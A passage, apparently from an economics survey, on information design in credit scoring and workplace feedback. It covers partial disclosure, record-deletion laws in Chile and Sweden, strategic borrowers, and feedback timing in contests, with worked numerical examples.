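Suppose a credit bureau can recognise the high type but cannot tell the other two apart. If it tells lenders what it knows, the high type gets a price of 0.84, and the other two lose the subsidy the high type had been giving them. Those two are worth 0.21 on average, which is less than the middle type will accept, so the middle type leaves. The price then falls to 0.12, and only the low type borrows at it. The average gain drops to 0.18.

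A score that identified all three types would bring the average gain back to 0.20, because each type could then borrow at its own price. The effect of information is therefore not monotone, since a partly informative score does worse than either full disclosure or none. A bureau that cannot separate the low and middle types does better to disclose nothing, or to disclose less about the high type. For example, it could identify three eighths of the high types at random and leave the rest in the pool. The pool's price would then be 0.36, just enough to keep its high types in, and everyone would still borrow.

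The two policies that yield 0.20 distribute it very differently. Lenders break even, so borrowers receive all the gains. With no score, the low type gains 0.36, the middle type 0.18 and the high type 0.06. With full information, the gains are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.48.

### Which borrowers to group together

The price a lender offers a group of borrowers depends on who accepts it as well as on the group's average risk, so designing a credit score is not a posterior-mean problem. Immorlica and colleagues still write it as a linear program, in which the bureau chooses how often each group of borrowers receives each message and lenders must break even on every message.

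The optimal score depends on each group's elasticity, the percentage by which the average value of its loans rises when the price rises by 1%. A high elasticity means better terms attract much safer borrowers. Immorlica and colleagues derive three conditions for an optimal score. First, a message should generally cover at most two of the groups that the bureau can tell apart. Second, if two groups that would get similar prices on their own share a message, the one with the higher price should have the lower elasticity. Third, if two messages have similar prices, the one with the higher price should have the higher elasticity.

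To see why, suppose two groups would get prices of 0.80 and 0.70 on their own, and the bureau considers moving some borrowers from each into a shared message with a price of 0.75. If the stronger group has an elasticity of 0.2, cutting its price by five cents lowers the average value of its loans by one cent, so lenders make four cents on each. If the weaker group has an elasticity of 0.6, raising its price by five cents raises the average value by three cents, so lenders lose two cents on each. Lenders break even with two weaker borrowers for every stronger one, so twice as many borrowers get a better price as get a worse one, and the total gain rises. With the elasticities swapped, lenders would need two stronger borrowers for every weaker one to break even, and the bureau should keep the groups apart.

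A similar argument explains why at most two groups share a message. If three groups share one, the bureau can raise the price for one pair and lower it for another, or do the reverse, and one of these changes nearly always helps.

Immorlica and colleagues apply the method to rural Thailand, using monthly surveys of 541 farming and business households from 1999 to 2011. The main lender, a government-owned agricultural bank, sets interest rates by coarse rules that it seldom updates. The researchers use changes in these rates to estimate how the interest rate affects who borrows and who repays. The optimal score would raise welfare by roughly $3 per household per month, or about 0.45% of a typical loan, compared with telling lenders everything in the survey. Compared with an ordinary repayment forecast, it puts more weight on signs that a farmer is solvent and less on the farmer's current cash.

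To avoid overstating the gain, the researchers designed the score on half of the households and measured its effect on the other half, repeating this twenty times. But they measured the gain against full disclosure, not against the bank's existing ratings. They also assumed that competing lenders set prices, although one state bank makes a large share of the loans. The estimate is therefore more useful as evidence that withholding some data can help than as a forecast of what a Thai credit bureau would achieve.

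### Bond ratings and effort

Companies' default probabilities vary continuously, but rating agencies use only about two dozen grades. In *Can information imprecision be valuable?*, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor (2024) show that this coarseness can raise welfare by making some firms work harder. In their model, good firms have projects worth financing and bad firms do not. Intermediate firms have worthwhile projects only if they make an effort that investors can't see. A firm that must repay more keeps less of the gains from a success, so it has less reason to make the effort.

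Suppose every project costs 1 and pays 1.6 if it succeeds. Good firms always succeed. Intermediate firms succeed with probability 0.8 if they make an effort that costs them 0.12, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. Under exact ratings, an intermediate firm would have to repay at least 1.25 for investors to break even, even if it made the effort. Effort would then raise its expected profit by only 0.3 × (1.6 − 1.25) = 0.105, which is less than the effort costs. Investors foresee this and refuse to lend. If one rating covers equal numbers of good and intermediate firms, the repayment falls to about 1.11. Effort then raises an intermediate firm's expected profit by about 0.147, so the firm makes the effort and gets financed. Good firms also repay about 1.11, whereas they would repay only 1 under exact ratings.

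Pooling improves incentives in lending because a borrower's reward for effort is whatever is left after repaying the loan. In the earlier hiring example, pooling weakened incentives, so the school had to give fewer As to unskilled students to get students to work.

Good firms would rather have exact ratings. Biswas and colleagues find that if precise ratings cost nothing to produce, some coarseness is always best for society, but an unregulated market never provides it. A regulator could then encourage coarse ratings by capping the agency's fee. Biswas and colleagues assume that the agency follows its announced scale, though an agency may be tempted to favour paying clients. Their model also predicts more precise ratings in recessions, when there are fewer good firms to support the intermediate ratings, and they cite evidence of this pattern. None of this explains why there are two dozen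 grades instead of three or four. Simpler reasons for coarse ratings may matter too, such as loan specialists deciding better with a few categories.

### How long a default stays on file

A limit on the age of credit records is also a disclosure rule. If a bureau deletes defaults after seven years, lenders get the same message about a borrower who defaulted eight years ago as about one who never defaulted. Section 605 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US federal law on credit files, bars bureaus from reporting bankruptcies after ten years and most other negative items after seven. Swedish law requires bureaus to delete a missed payment after three years.

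Keeping perfect records of defaults can weaken the incentive to repay, although deleting old defaults could weaken it too. *The Design of Credit Information Systems*, by Bhaskar and Thomas, studies a market that punishes defaulters by excluding them for a time. If lenders can see exactly when each exclusion will end, they want to lend to borrowers who are close to that date. This undermines the punishment, and no lending takes place in the model, however far back the records go. Coarser records improve the outcome.

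*Information Design in Consumer Credit Markets* (Blattner, Hartwig and Nelson, 2022) estimates the value of credit records in the US, using a sample of TransUnion credit files. In the model, records are useful only if the people most eager to borrow tend to be the riskiest and if risk persists. Without the first condition, there is no adverse selection to correct, and without the second, past defaults are little help in predicting future ones. The paper estimates a correlation of 0.65 between demand and risk, and a persistence of 0.73 for risk over three and a half years, so both conditions hold to a moderate degree.

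They estimate that if welfare under full information is 100, it would be about 85 with no credit records and is about 95 under the current system. Current reporting therefore closes roughly two thirds of the gap between no records and full information. Over 40% of consumers are still priced out of loans that would be worth making, compared with about 55% if there were no records. The remaining welfare loss is small because most of these people value a loan only slightly more than it would cost to provide.

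Abolishing records would mainly hurt people who have borrowed recently and never defaulted. Recent borrowers with a past default would gain, as would people who have neither borrowed recently nor defaulted. This last group is in what Blattner and colleagues call the "no history trap". Lenders group them with riskier people and charge them higher rates, so they don't borrow and never build the record that would get them a better rate. Shortening records, or deleting defaults sooner, would help some of them escape but would cause some unraveling elsewhere. In preliminary estimates, people with no history or only old defaults gain substantially from coarser records, and the overall loss of efficiency is modest.

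In this model, default is bad luck whose probability depends on a person's type, so shorter credit records cannot make anyone less careful about repaying. Blattner and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that people default mostly because they are short of cash, not because they have weighed the effect on future loans. The assumption is reasonable for small changes in the length of records, but less so for abolishing them.

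#### Chile's deletion of defaults

In February 2012, a new Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of anyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos in total, about $5,000. This covered 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans through their regulator, but no longer those on student loans, car loans and store cards.

Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*, predicted each borrower's cost to lenders with and without the deleted default records, then compared people whose predicted cost rose or fell with people whose predicted cost stayed the same. Borrowing rose by about 12% among people whose predicted cost fell (by 29% on average) and dropped by 6.4% among those whose predicted cost rose (by 22% on average). The second group was much larger, because most people had no default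 to delete. The first group's extra borrowing offset less than a third of the second group's reduction, so total borrowing across the two groups fell by 3.5%.

Predicted costs rose most for people with clean records who otherwise resembled defaulters. They tended to be poorer, were less likely to own a home and had borrowed little. Predicted costs barely changed for large borrowers with long bank histories, since banks could still judge them by their other data. A policy meant to help disadvantaged borrowers therefore took credit away from others in much the same position.

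Even though borrowing fell, deletion could still have raised welfare if each extra peso lent to the winners had created about three times as much value as each peso the losers gave up. Liberman and colleagues think this unlikely, because the cost of lending changed little as borrowing rose or fell, which suggests that adverse selection was weak in both groups. They did not observe interest rates, but they find a welfare loss under a wide range of assumptions about lenders' profit margins.

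#### Why the two results differ

Both studies find that removing information lowers total welfare. Their results differ for people with little credit history and no defaults, who gain in the American simulation but lost in Chile. A likely reason is that the two policies pool these people with different groups. Abolishing all US records would pool them with the many borrowers who have excellent histories. Chile deleted only one kind of information, so banks could still identify the best customers, and they put people with little history in the same group as former defaulters.

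The age of the deleted defaults matters too. A shorter US time limit would remove the oldest defaults, which are the least predictive of present risk. Chile's law also removed recent ones, but only once, and within three years the number of people in the default registry had nearly returned to its previous level. The American estimates are for the long run, in which people who get a first loan can build a record. Neither study measures how a permanent rule would affect the incentive to repay.

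#### Records and jobs

Employers receive credit records as well as lenders. In Sweden, employers' background checks make up roughly 15% of all enquiries to the credit registry. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, use a change in when the registry deleted missed payments. Until October 2003, it deleted them at the end of the third calendar year after the missed payment, and afterwards exactly three years after it. A person who defaulted in February 2001 therefore had the default on record for up to eight months less than one who defaulted in February 2000. The change made little or no difference for people who defaulted late in the year.

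Among people who had ever borrowed from a pawnbroker, earlier deletion raised the chance of having a job that year by about three percentage points. They also earned more and were less likely to be self-employed. Better access to credit could explain part of this, for example by paying for a longer job search. But deletion also improved access to credit in areas of high unemployment, where Bos and colleagues found no detectable effect on jobs. They conclude that employers' checks probably account for some of the effect.

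The comparison cannot show whether total employment rose. Some of these jobs might otherwise have gone to applicants with clean records, just as the gains to some borrowers in Chile came partly from losses to others. Still, a record length that suits the credit market may be too long once we count its effect on hiring.

### When a rating can help everyone

Every change in the Chilean, Swedish and American cases had winners and possible losers. Doval and Smolin (2023), in *Persuasion and Welfare*, ask when a disclosure policy can make every group better off than no disclosure. Each group's payoff is an average over the messages its members receive, and the proportions of favourable and unfavourable messages differ across groups.

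In one of their examples, a lender approves each applicant with a probability equal to the applicant's expected chance of repaying. The overall approval rate is then the same under every rating policy, for the same reason that grades cannot change the average wage when wages equal expected ability. Ratings only move approvals from one group to another. A regulator who wants to help a particular group should mix its members with each stronger group separately, because in a larger pool they would share the benefit with other weak applicants.

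Doval and Smolin's general test uses a planner who gives each group some weight and maximises the weighted total of their welfare. Some disclosure policy makes every group better off if and only if the planner would gain from disclosing something under every possible set of weights.

The three-borrower example fails the test, because with equal weights, lending without a score already yields the maximum of 0.20. Suppose instead that 60% of borrowers are low types, 20% are middle and 20% are high. The average promise is now worth only 0.30, so the high type leaves. The middle type then leaves too, and only the low type borrows, at a price of 0.12. Exact scores would bring the other two types back without making the low type worse off.

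The bureau can even make all three types strictly better off. It identifies the middle types and half of the high types, and pools the other high types with a third of the low types. Promises in that pool are worth 0.36 on average, which is just enough for the high types to accept. The expected gain rises from 0.06 to 0.14 for a low type, from 0 to 0.06 for a middle type and from 0 to 0.24 for a high type. As with the grading lotteries, borrowers of the same type get different treatment by chance.

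A score can therefore help everyone if adverse selection would drive out all but the riskiest borrowers without one. The American estimates suggest that adverse selection in the US is not that strong, so some people there would be better off with no credit records.

### Lenders who stop supplying data

A credit bureau can disclose only what lenders tell it. In the US, no law requires lenders to report anything, and a lender may buy other lenders' data without supplying its own. A lender that does report must include items such as balances, missed payments and credit limits, but it can leave out how much a cardholder paid each month.

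Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad (2025), in *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets*, find that the proportion of credit card accounts with this payment information fell by 53 percentage points between 2013 and 2022. None of the six largest card lenders now shares it. Over the same period, sharing of payment data increased for mortgages, car loans and unsecured loans.

The decline came after the bureaus began, in 2013, to sell histories that combined balances with payments. Rival lenders could use these to tell apart customers with the same balance and send them targeted offers. For example, two cardholders may both have a statement balance of $3,000, but one pays the minimum and owes interest, while the other pays in full and spends another $3,000 the next month, which earns the lender fees from shops. After the histories went on sale, cardholders whose lenders had been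 sharing payments opened more new cards than others did.

The lenders that stopped sharing had the most to protect. Their interest and fees net of bad debts were 36% higher than those of lenders that continued, before accounting for the cost of funds and other expenses, and their customers spent 31% more on average. This is the opposite of the class where students could show their own transcripts, in which the best students disclosed first and silence became a bad sign. Rivals may well infer that the lenders that stopped sharing have valuable customers, but they cannot tell which customers to approach.

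Payment data improved predictions of lenders' income from shops' fees, net of rewards, by 31%, but improved predictions of interest and fees, net of bad debts, by only 4%. The missing data therefore probably matter more for competition than for judging who will repay. Requiring lenders to share data can restore some competition. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad report that when the US Federal Trade Commission made lenders share credit limits, cardholders who appeared lower-risk in the new data took out more cards from other lenders.

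A bureau may therefore lose data by using them in a score. The basic persuasion model does not include this constraint.

### Borrowers who respond to the formula

Borrowers can also change the behaviour that a score is based on. For example, many scores use credit utilisation, the share of a borrower's credit limit that is in use. Someone who spreads the same spending over several cards looks safer without being any safer. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, works out how to design a score when borrowers do this.

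In Ball's model, the bureau and the lender both want the most accurate estimate of creditworthiness, and the borrower wants the highest one. A borrower distorts each feature by an amount equal to its weight in the lender's decision times the borrower's ability to distort it. This ability varies among borrowers, so the lender can't tell a safe borrower from one who is good at gaming the score. If everyone had the same ability, the lender could subtract the distortion.

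Suppose creditworthiness is the sum of two unrelated parts, each with a variance of 1. Utilisation, scaled so that higher is better, reveals one part, but borrowers can distort it, and their ability to do so has a variance of 4. The age of a borrower's oldest account reveals the other part, and nobody can change it. If the lender sees both features, its weight *b* on utilisation must satisfy *b* = 1/(1 + 4*b*²), so *b* = 0.5.

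The lender would do better if it could commit to a weight of 0.42 on utilisation, because borrowers would then distort utilisation less. But that would make utilisation more reliable, and the lender would want to raise the weight to 0.59. Borrowers would foresee this, so they would not believe a promise of 0.42.

A score helps by hiding utilisation inside a total. The best linear score puts a weight of 0.44 on utilisation and 1.09 on account age. Without the extra weight on age, the score would understate differences between borrowers, and the lender would notice and scale the whole score up. With these weights, the score is right on average, and the lender cannot separate the two features to reweight them.

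| Arrangement | Weight on utilisation | Weight on account age | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Lender sees only the best score | 0.44 | 1.09 | 0.47 |
| Lender can commit to a decision rule | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Ball shows that with several features, the best score almost always leads to better lending decisions than full disclosure, even though it gives the lender less information. With only one feature, a score would not help, because the lender could undo any change in the feature's weight by rescaling. Ball's result covers linear scores and assumes that the ability to game a feature is unrelated to creditworthiness. It also assumes that the changes borrowers make are pure distortion, but many of the things people do to raise their scores, such as paying off debt, also make them safer borrowers.

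*Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) studies a lender that wants to encourage such improvements without revealing its lending rule. The disclosure rule now covers what the lender reveals about its own standard, and the borrower is the receiver. Paying down existing debt before applying for a loan may turn a rejection into an approval, but the borrower may also be too far below the standard for it to help, or already above it.

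Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that paying down debt would turn a borrower's rejection into an approval. Approval is worth 1 to the borrower, rejection is worth −1, and paying costs 1. If the lender reveals nothing, the expected benefit of paying is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the cost, so nobody pays. If the lender reveals its whole rule, the 20% who need to pay do so. The lender can instead recommend paying to everyone in that 20% and to a quarter of the other borrowers. Paying then changes the decision for half of those who get the recommendation, so its expected benefit to them is 0.5 × 2 = 1. That is just enough to cover the cost, and 40% of borrowers pay down debt.

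In general, if paying makes the difference with probability *p* and costs *c* < 2, the lender can recommend paying to a share *p*(2 − *c*)/(*c*(1 − *p*)) of the borrowers whom paying won't help. If this exceeds 1, it can recommend paying to all of them. This works like giving As to some unskilled students. The borrower again gains nothing on average compared with no advice, and would prefer to know the lending rule.

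Harris and colleagues tested their method in simulations based on 9,282 home-equity borrowers. The best recommendations always did at least as well for the lender as revealing everything or nothing, and their advantage was largest when borrowers were most uncertain about the rule. The financial histories were real, but the researchers made up the available actions and their costs, and the simulated borrowers followed any advice that was in their interest. It is an open question how many real applicants would follow advice they knew to be unnecessary or useless half the time.

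## What to tell workers about their performance, and when

A performance review goes to the worker it describes, rather than to a third party such as a recruiter or lender, and the worker may respond by working harder, easing off or leaving. The firm can also give feedback more than once, so it has to choose when to give it as well as what to say, and workers draw conclusions from silence in the meantime.

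### A single encouraging message

Suppose a firm wants all its trainees to stay on a demanding track that leads to promotion. Two in five are suited to it. After allowing for the effort, a suited trainee gains 4 by completing the track, and an unsuited one loses 6. The firm knows who is suited, but the trainees do not.

If the firm says nothing, a trainee expects 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 6 = −2 from continuing, and leaves. If it tells everyone the truth, only the suited 40% stay. But trainees will continue as long as they believe they have at least a 60% chance of being suited, so the firm can encourage all the suited ones and 4/9 of the others. Out of 100 trainees, it then encourages about 67, of whom 40 are suited, and all 67 stay.

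Like the recruiter in the hiring example, the trainees gain nothing on average from the message, whereas learning the truth would have gained them an average of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 each. The message harms the 27 unsuited trainees who stay.

### When it pays to wait

In *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards*, Liu (2021) asks when an employer can do better than this by releasing information over time. Liu's example is a laboratory head who knows how much credit a project would bring a postdoctoral researcher but cannot tie the postdoc's salary to results.

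Suppose finishing a project is worth 15 to the postdoc if it is good and 2.5 if it is bad. Each year of effort subtracts 4 from the postdoc's payoff, and the postdoc discounts the future at 10% a year. Good and bad projects both take two and a half years on average. Working on a project until it is finished is then worth 4 to the postdoc if the project is good and −6 if it is bad, as for the trainees. If two in five projects are good, the best single message gets the postdoc to complete all the good projects and 4/9 of the bad ones.

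The head could instead promise to say nothing for 14 months and then reveal the truth. The postdoc would start every project and, after 14 months, drop any unfinished bad ones. Fourteen months is the longest delay the postdoc will accept. Compared with the single message, the postdoc does more work on bad projects early and less later, so the delay suits a head who is in a hurry. If the head faces a promotion review and discounts the future at 35% a year, the delay secures 59% of the value of completing every bad project, compared with 44% under the single message. For a head who discounts at 5%, the delay secures only 41%.

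Liu proves that if good and bad projects take equally long, delaying disclosure helps if and only if the employer is less patient than the worker. In that case, the best policy is to reveal everything all at once, as late as the worker will tolerate. Since employers are usually more patient than workers, this argument alone would seldom justify a delay.

A more common reason to speak again is that workers become discouraged. If good projects tend to finish sooner than bad ones, a long spell without a result is a bad sign, and a postdoc who heard one encouraging message will eventually give up even on a good project. The head can prevent this by promising to reveal the truth when the postdoc would otherwise quit. The promise keeps good projects going without weakening the postdoc's motivation beforehand, so even a patient employer gains. A patient employer gains more by revealing the truth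 at a random date, with the odds set so that continued silence no longer discourages the postdoc.

### Silence first, then full transparency

Many firms can pay workers for results as well as report results to them. In *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025) work out the best combination of pay and feedback when the firm has only an all-or-nothing measure of performance. In their main application, an associate at a professional partnership works until evidence (a "success") shows that the associate is good enough to be a partner. Only the firm sees the success. The firm also values the associate's working hours for their own sake, but cannot observe effort.

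An associate can succeed only once and has no reason to keep working after learning of the success. The firm therefore gets more effort by withholding the news than by reporting it immediately, but an associate who may already have succeeded needs a larger reward to continue.

Suppose a year of an associate's work is worth $300,000 to the firm and costs the associate $100,000 in effort. The chance of success is constant over time, and half of associates succeed within two years. The firm stops employing those who haven't succeeded after six years. If the firm reports every success immediately, a $289,000 bonus for success is just enough to keep associates working. They work 2.5 years on average, and the firm nets $505,000 from each.

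The best policy is to say nothing for the first two years and, after that, to report any success immediately. An associate who succeeds in the silent phase earns a bonus of $577,000, and one who succeeds later earns $289,000. The early bonus is twice as large because, by the end of the second year, there is an even chance that the associate has already succeeded, which makes further effort half as likely to earn the bonus. Associates work for 3.1 years on average, and the firm nets $528,000.

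The firm cannot save money by starting with a small bonus and raising it as associates become less sure that their work still matters, because the associates would rest first and try to succeed later, when success paid more. A larger bonus at any date therefore requires larger bonuses at every earlier date. Ely and colleagues call this backward compounding, and it is why hiding information costs the firm more later than earlier.

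Suppose instead that the firm reports successes immediately for four years and is silent for the last two. The bonus in the silent phase must again be $577,000. To stop associates from waiting for it, the firm must now pay at least $377,000 for successes in the first four years. The silence also adds less effort, because only a quarter of associates are still working when it begins. The firm nets at most $444,000, less than it would with no silence.

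Silence is worthwhile only if effort costs the worker less than half of what it is worth to the firm. If a year's effort cost $75,000 in this example, the silent phase would last 3.2 years, and at $150,000 it would disappear. The best policy always includes a transparent phase, because a fully informed worker is the cheapest to motivate.

Unlike the trainees who received misleading encouragement, associates do better under the silent policy than under full transparency. They earn about $88,000 more than their effort costs them, compared with nothing when the firm reports every success, because this firm has to pay them extra when it withholds news of their successes. If associates could stop for good but not pause and restart, the firm could withhold that news throughout and pay only what their effort cost.

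The case for silence also depends on how coarse the measure is. According to the slides for *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, if a worker can succeed repeatedly, the firm should report each success and pay the same bonus for each. So a firm that can count every sale has no reason of this kind to hide the total. But if observing successes is expensive enough, the firm does better to monitor less and stay silent for repeated periods. If associates sometimes learn of their own successes, for example from a grateful client, the firm can offer a smaller early bonus but gets less effort and is worse off.

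### Reviews that decide who stays

Professional firms also use reviews to decide whom to keep. In Smolin (2021), *Dynamic Evaluation Design*, neither the firm nor the worker knows how productive the worker is. The wage is a fixed share of expected productivity, so it changes with every evaluation, and the worker can quit at any time for an outside option. The model has no hidden effort, and the firm chooses only what to evaluate and when.

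An example in Smolin's 2017 working paper shows why a firm might hold a single, late review. Half of the workers are productive and succeed in half of all periods, while the rest never succeed. A success is worth 1, which the firm and the worker split equally. A new worker's wage is therefore 1/8 per period, less than the 1/5 available elsewhere, so nobody takes the job without evaluations.

If the firm reports performance every period, workers join hoping for a success, which would permanently raise their wage to 1/4. Without a success, their wage falls to 1/12 after one period and 1/20 after two, and then they quit. A quarter of the productive workers quit this way because of bad luck.

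The firm does better by saying nothing until period 10 and then revealing everything. By then, only about one productive worker in a thousand has had no success. Workers who have succeeded stay at a wage of 1/4, and the others leave.

| Policy | Worker's payoff per period | Firm's payoff per period |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 0.20 | 0 |
| Evaluation every period | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| One review at period 10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

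A later review would be better for the firm, but then workers would not join. Smolin proves that the firm's best policy always gives workers exactly the value of their outside option, and that no other policy could make both sides better off. What workers learn affects payoffs only by changing when they quit. Evaluations spread out wages without changing the average, as grades do when wages equal expected ability.

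The firm can achieve this outcome by telling workers only whether to stay or go. Under fairly general conditions, everyone with the same tenure then earns the same wage, and the wage never falls, because each review removes weaker workers and raises the average productivity of those who remain. So pay can rise with seniority even if nobody gets better at the job. Wages jump at widely spaced review dates if successes are rare, as with court victories or new drugs, and rise steadily if any period's work can reveal that a worker is incompetent.

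General Electric announced in 2015 that it was replacing annual reviews with more frequent conversations, and Smolin's example suggests that this could lead a firm to lose productive people who have an unlucky start. But the example assumes that workers cannot judge their own results and that a good review does not bring better offers from other firms. Both assumptions make a late review look better than it might be in practice.

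### Telling contestants where they stand

When workers compete for one promotion, the others also learn from a report on any one of them. In the simplest contest, between two evenly matched workers, an extra hour of work is most likely to change the result when they are level. If one is far ahead, it is unlikely to change the result, so both ease off. Feedback therefore raises effort when it shows that the contest is close and lowers effort when it shows that one worker is far ahead.

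Aoyagi (2010) finds that whether feedback raises average effort depends on how quickly the marginal cost of effort rises. Suppose a contest is equally likely to be close, in which case an extra unit of effort is worth 9 to each contestant, or lopsided, in which case it is worth 1. If the marginal cost of effort *e* is *e*², contestants who know the score choose 3 or 1, an average of 2. Contestants who don't know it act on the average value of 5 and choose √5, or about 2.24. Withholding the score produces more effort here because marginal cost rises ever more steeply, so learning that the contest is close raises effort by less than learning that it is lopsided lowers it. If the marginal cost is √*e* instead, average effort is 41 with feedback and 25 without.

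Feedback has further effects if workers are unsure of their own ability, because they then learn about their productivity as well as their position. In Ederer's *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments* (2010), a good interim result can make a worker's lead look safe, which reduces effort, but it can also suggest that the worker's effort is unusually productive, which increases it. Workers also have a reason to work harder before the review to influence it. *When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* shows that the date of an interim report changes the size of its effect on total effort but not whether the effect is positive or negative. The effect is largest when the report comes after the halfway point.

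#### Contests that restart

In the contests so far, the firm chooses only the feedback. Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, let it also choose how to divide the prize and when to end the contest. As with the associates, each contestant can succeed only once, and the firm sees successes but not effort.

Suppose two salespeople compete for $100,000 by trying to win a major client. Effort costs each of them $75,000 a year, and either one working alone would take a year on average to win the client. If the first to succeed takes the whole prize, the contest ends after six months on average. The firm then pays $100,000 for effort that cost the two salespeople a combined $75,000.

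In the cyclical design, the firm sets a provisional deadline by which each contestant has an even chance of success, about eight months in this example. If anyone has succeeded by then, the contest ends and those who succeeded share the prize equally. Otherwise, the contest starts again. A contestant who succeeds gets $100,000 if the rival fails and $50,000 if the rival also succeeds, or $75,000 on average. This just covers the expected cost of winning a client, so the firm gets the full $100,000 worth of effort.

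The firm tells each salesperson about their own success immediately and about their rival's only at the deadline. A salesperson who learned that the rival had succeeded would give up, because half of the prize is not worth the effort. If the firm hid a salesperson's own success, they would think it more and more likely that they had already succeeded as time passed, and would need an ever larger reward to keep trying.

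Other designs get just as much effort from contestants. The fastest are "second chance" contests, in which the first success starts a countdown for the other contestant. In this example the countdown lasts about five months. If the second salesperson succeeds in that time, they receive $75,000 and the first keeps $25,000. The contest takes ten months on average, compared with eleven under the cyclical design. The later winner has to receive more than the earlier one, which employees might find hard to accept.

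Fully informing contestants about their own success is no longer best when there are few contestants and effort costs less than a threshold, which is $50,000 a year in this example. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026), in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, find that the firm should then start with a silent phase and afterwards report each success as soon as it happens, as with a single associate. The prize works like a raffle in which an early success earns more tickets than a late one.

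### What workers infer from a decision to test them

The decision to assess someone can itself convey information. *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty* (Izgarshev and Lukyanov, 2025) studies a trainer who knows how hard a task is and can pay to test the trainee's ability before the trainee decides whether to prepare.

On an easy task, preparation helps weak trainees most, because able ones will probably pass anyway. On a hard task, it helps able trainees most, because weak ones will probably fail even if they prepare. Suppose preparation raises the chance of passing by 60 percentage points in these two cases and by 10 points in the other two, and trainees prepare only if they expect it to raise their chance by at least 30 points. Four in five trainees are able, and one task in five is hard. The trainer wants trainees to pass, and would pay for a test if it raised the pass rate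 by more than 30 points.

If trainees know how hard the task is, the trainer never tests them. On a hard task, everyone prepares without a test, and a test would only discourage weak trainees. On an easy task, a test would get only the weak trainees, a fifth of the total, to prepare, which would raise the pass rate by 12 percentage points.

When the trainer alone knows how hard the task is, trainees assume that an untested task is probably easy and do not prepare. In this case, the trainer tests trainees when the task is hard. Trainees infer from the test that the task is hard, and those who turn out to be able prepare for it, which raises the pass rate by 48 points. Announcing that the task is hard would not work, because a trainer with an easy task would say the same.

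A test result of "high ability" therefore motivates a trainee who believes the task is hard, but makes a trainee relax if they believe it is easy. Unlike the designers in the persuasion model, this trainer sees the task before deciding whether to test. A trainer who had to fix a testing policy in advance would not test at all.

### When knowing an employee's potential harms the firm

Firms often share assessments of an employee's potential with both the employee and the manager, so that the manager can assign suitable work. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, show that this can worsen assignments, even if the manager has the same goals as the firm.

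The manager also has to ask the employee about the project itself, such as how strong customer demand is. Employees like ambitious projects more than the firm does, because they keep the skills they learn even if they leave, so they have a reason to exaggerate a project's prospects. Kishishita and Tsujita assume that this reason is stronger for employees with high potential, who gain more from challenging work. A favourable assessment therefore widens the disagreement with the manager, who then has to discount what the employee says.

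In one numerical case, project conditions are uniform between 0 and 1, and an employee's potential is either 0.025 or 0.1. The best level of ambition for the firm is the sum of the two, but the employee gives potential 3⅔ times as much weight as the firm does. An employee known to have low potential can credibly report conditions in three grades, roughly poor, fair and good. One known to have high potential cannot credibly report anything, because they would always ask for the most ambitious project. If 40% of employees have high potential and the firm discloses nothing about potential, every employee can credibly report conditions in two grades.

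Full disclosure removes the manager's error about potential, which lowers the mean squared error of assignments by 0.0014. But the loss from poorer advice about projects rises by 0.0037. The total error rises about 5%, from 0.0437 to 0.0460.

Kishishita and Tsujita prove that the share of employees with high potential does not affect whether full disclosure is best. Full disclosure is best when the conflict of interest is very small, because employees' advice stays reliable, and when the conflict is so large that their advice is worthless anyway. In between, it can be best to disclose nothing or only part of the information. In the numerical case, the firm should disclose nothing if between 35% and 50% of employees have high potential. If fewer than 35% do, it should identify some of those with low potential and give everyone else the same favourable assessment. If more than 50% do, it should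 identify some of those with high potential and leave the others' potential unclear.

The gain from secrecy in this case is small, and it depends on the assumption that high potential makes employees exaggerate more. In the model, the employee and the manager receive the same information, so the analysis does not cover a firm that informs only the manager.

### Experiments with feedback at work

Feedback usually improves performance, but sometimes lowers it. Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 review of 607 measured effects found an average improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, but performance fell in more than a third of cases.

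Two workplace studies of rank feedback found opposite effects, although neither firm gave prizes for rank. Blanes i Vidal and Nossol (2011) studied piece-rate warehouse workers at a German company, whose productivity rose by about 7% when the company began telling them how their pay and productivity compared with their colleagues'. Barankay (2012) ran a three-year randomised trial with 1,754 furniture salespeople who worked on commission and had previously been told their rank. Those who were no longer told sold 11% more than the rest, and only the men's performance changed.

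People's expectations may help explain such differences. Azmat and co-authors (2019) told randomly chosen students at a Spanish university where they stood in the grade distribution. Most had underestimated their position, and after the good news those students did worse at first but later caught up. Laboratory participants likewise produced less after learning that they ranked better than they expected, and more after learning that they ranked worse. They also worked harder when they knew that they might learn their rank. These results support the persuasion model's premise that a message works by changing what people already believe. But they conflict with the trainee example, in which good news motivates. They fit better with Izgarshev and Lukyanov's easy task, where people who learn that they are doing well see less need to try. People may also care about rank itself. In an experiment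 with fixed pay, participants increased their effort most after coming first or last.

Laboratory contests only partly support tournament theory. In the simplest model, the leader and the follower gain equally from extra effort, so they ease off together. In one experiment with a single prize at the end, followers worked less than leaders who had made the same effort in the first round. When each round had its own prize, followers worked more than leaders. In another experiment, feedback lowered the quality of weak performers' work under both piece rates and tournament pay. Firms that need every employee's output, not just the winner's, have reason to worry about such effects.

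There is also some evidence that feedback and pay interact, as they do in Ely and colleagues' model of the associate. Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang (2023) randomly assigned store managers in a retail chain to regular review meetings, a profit bonus, both or neither. The meetings raised profits by 7–8%, but not when managers also received the bonus. The meetings covered managers' plans as well as their results, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of information.

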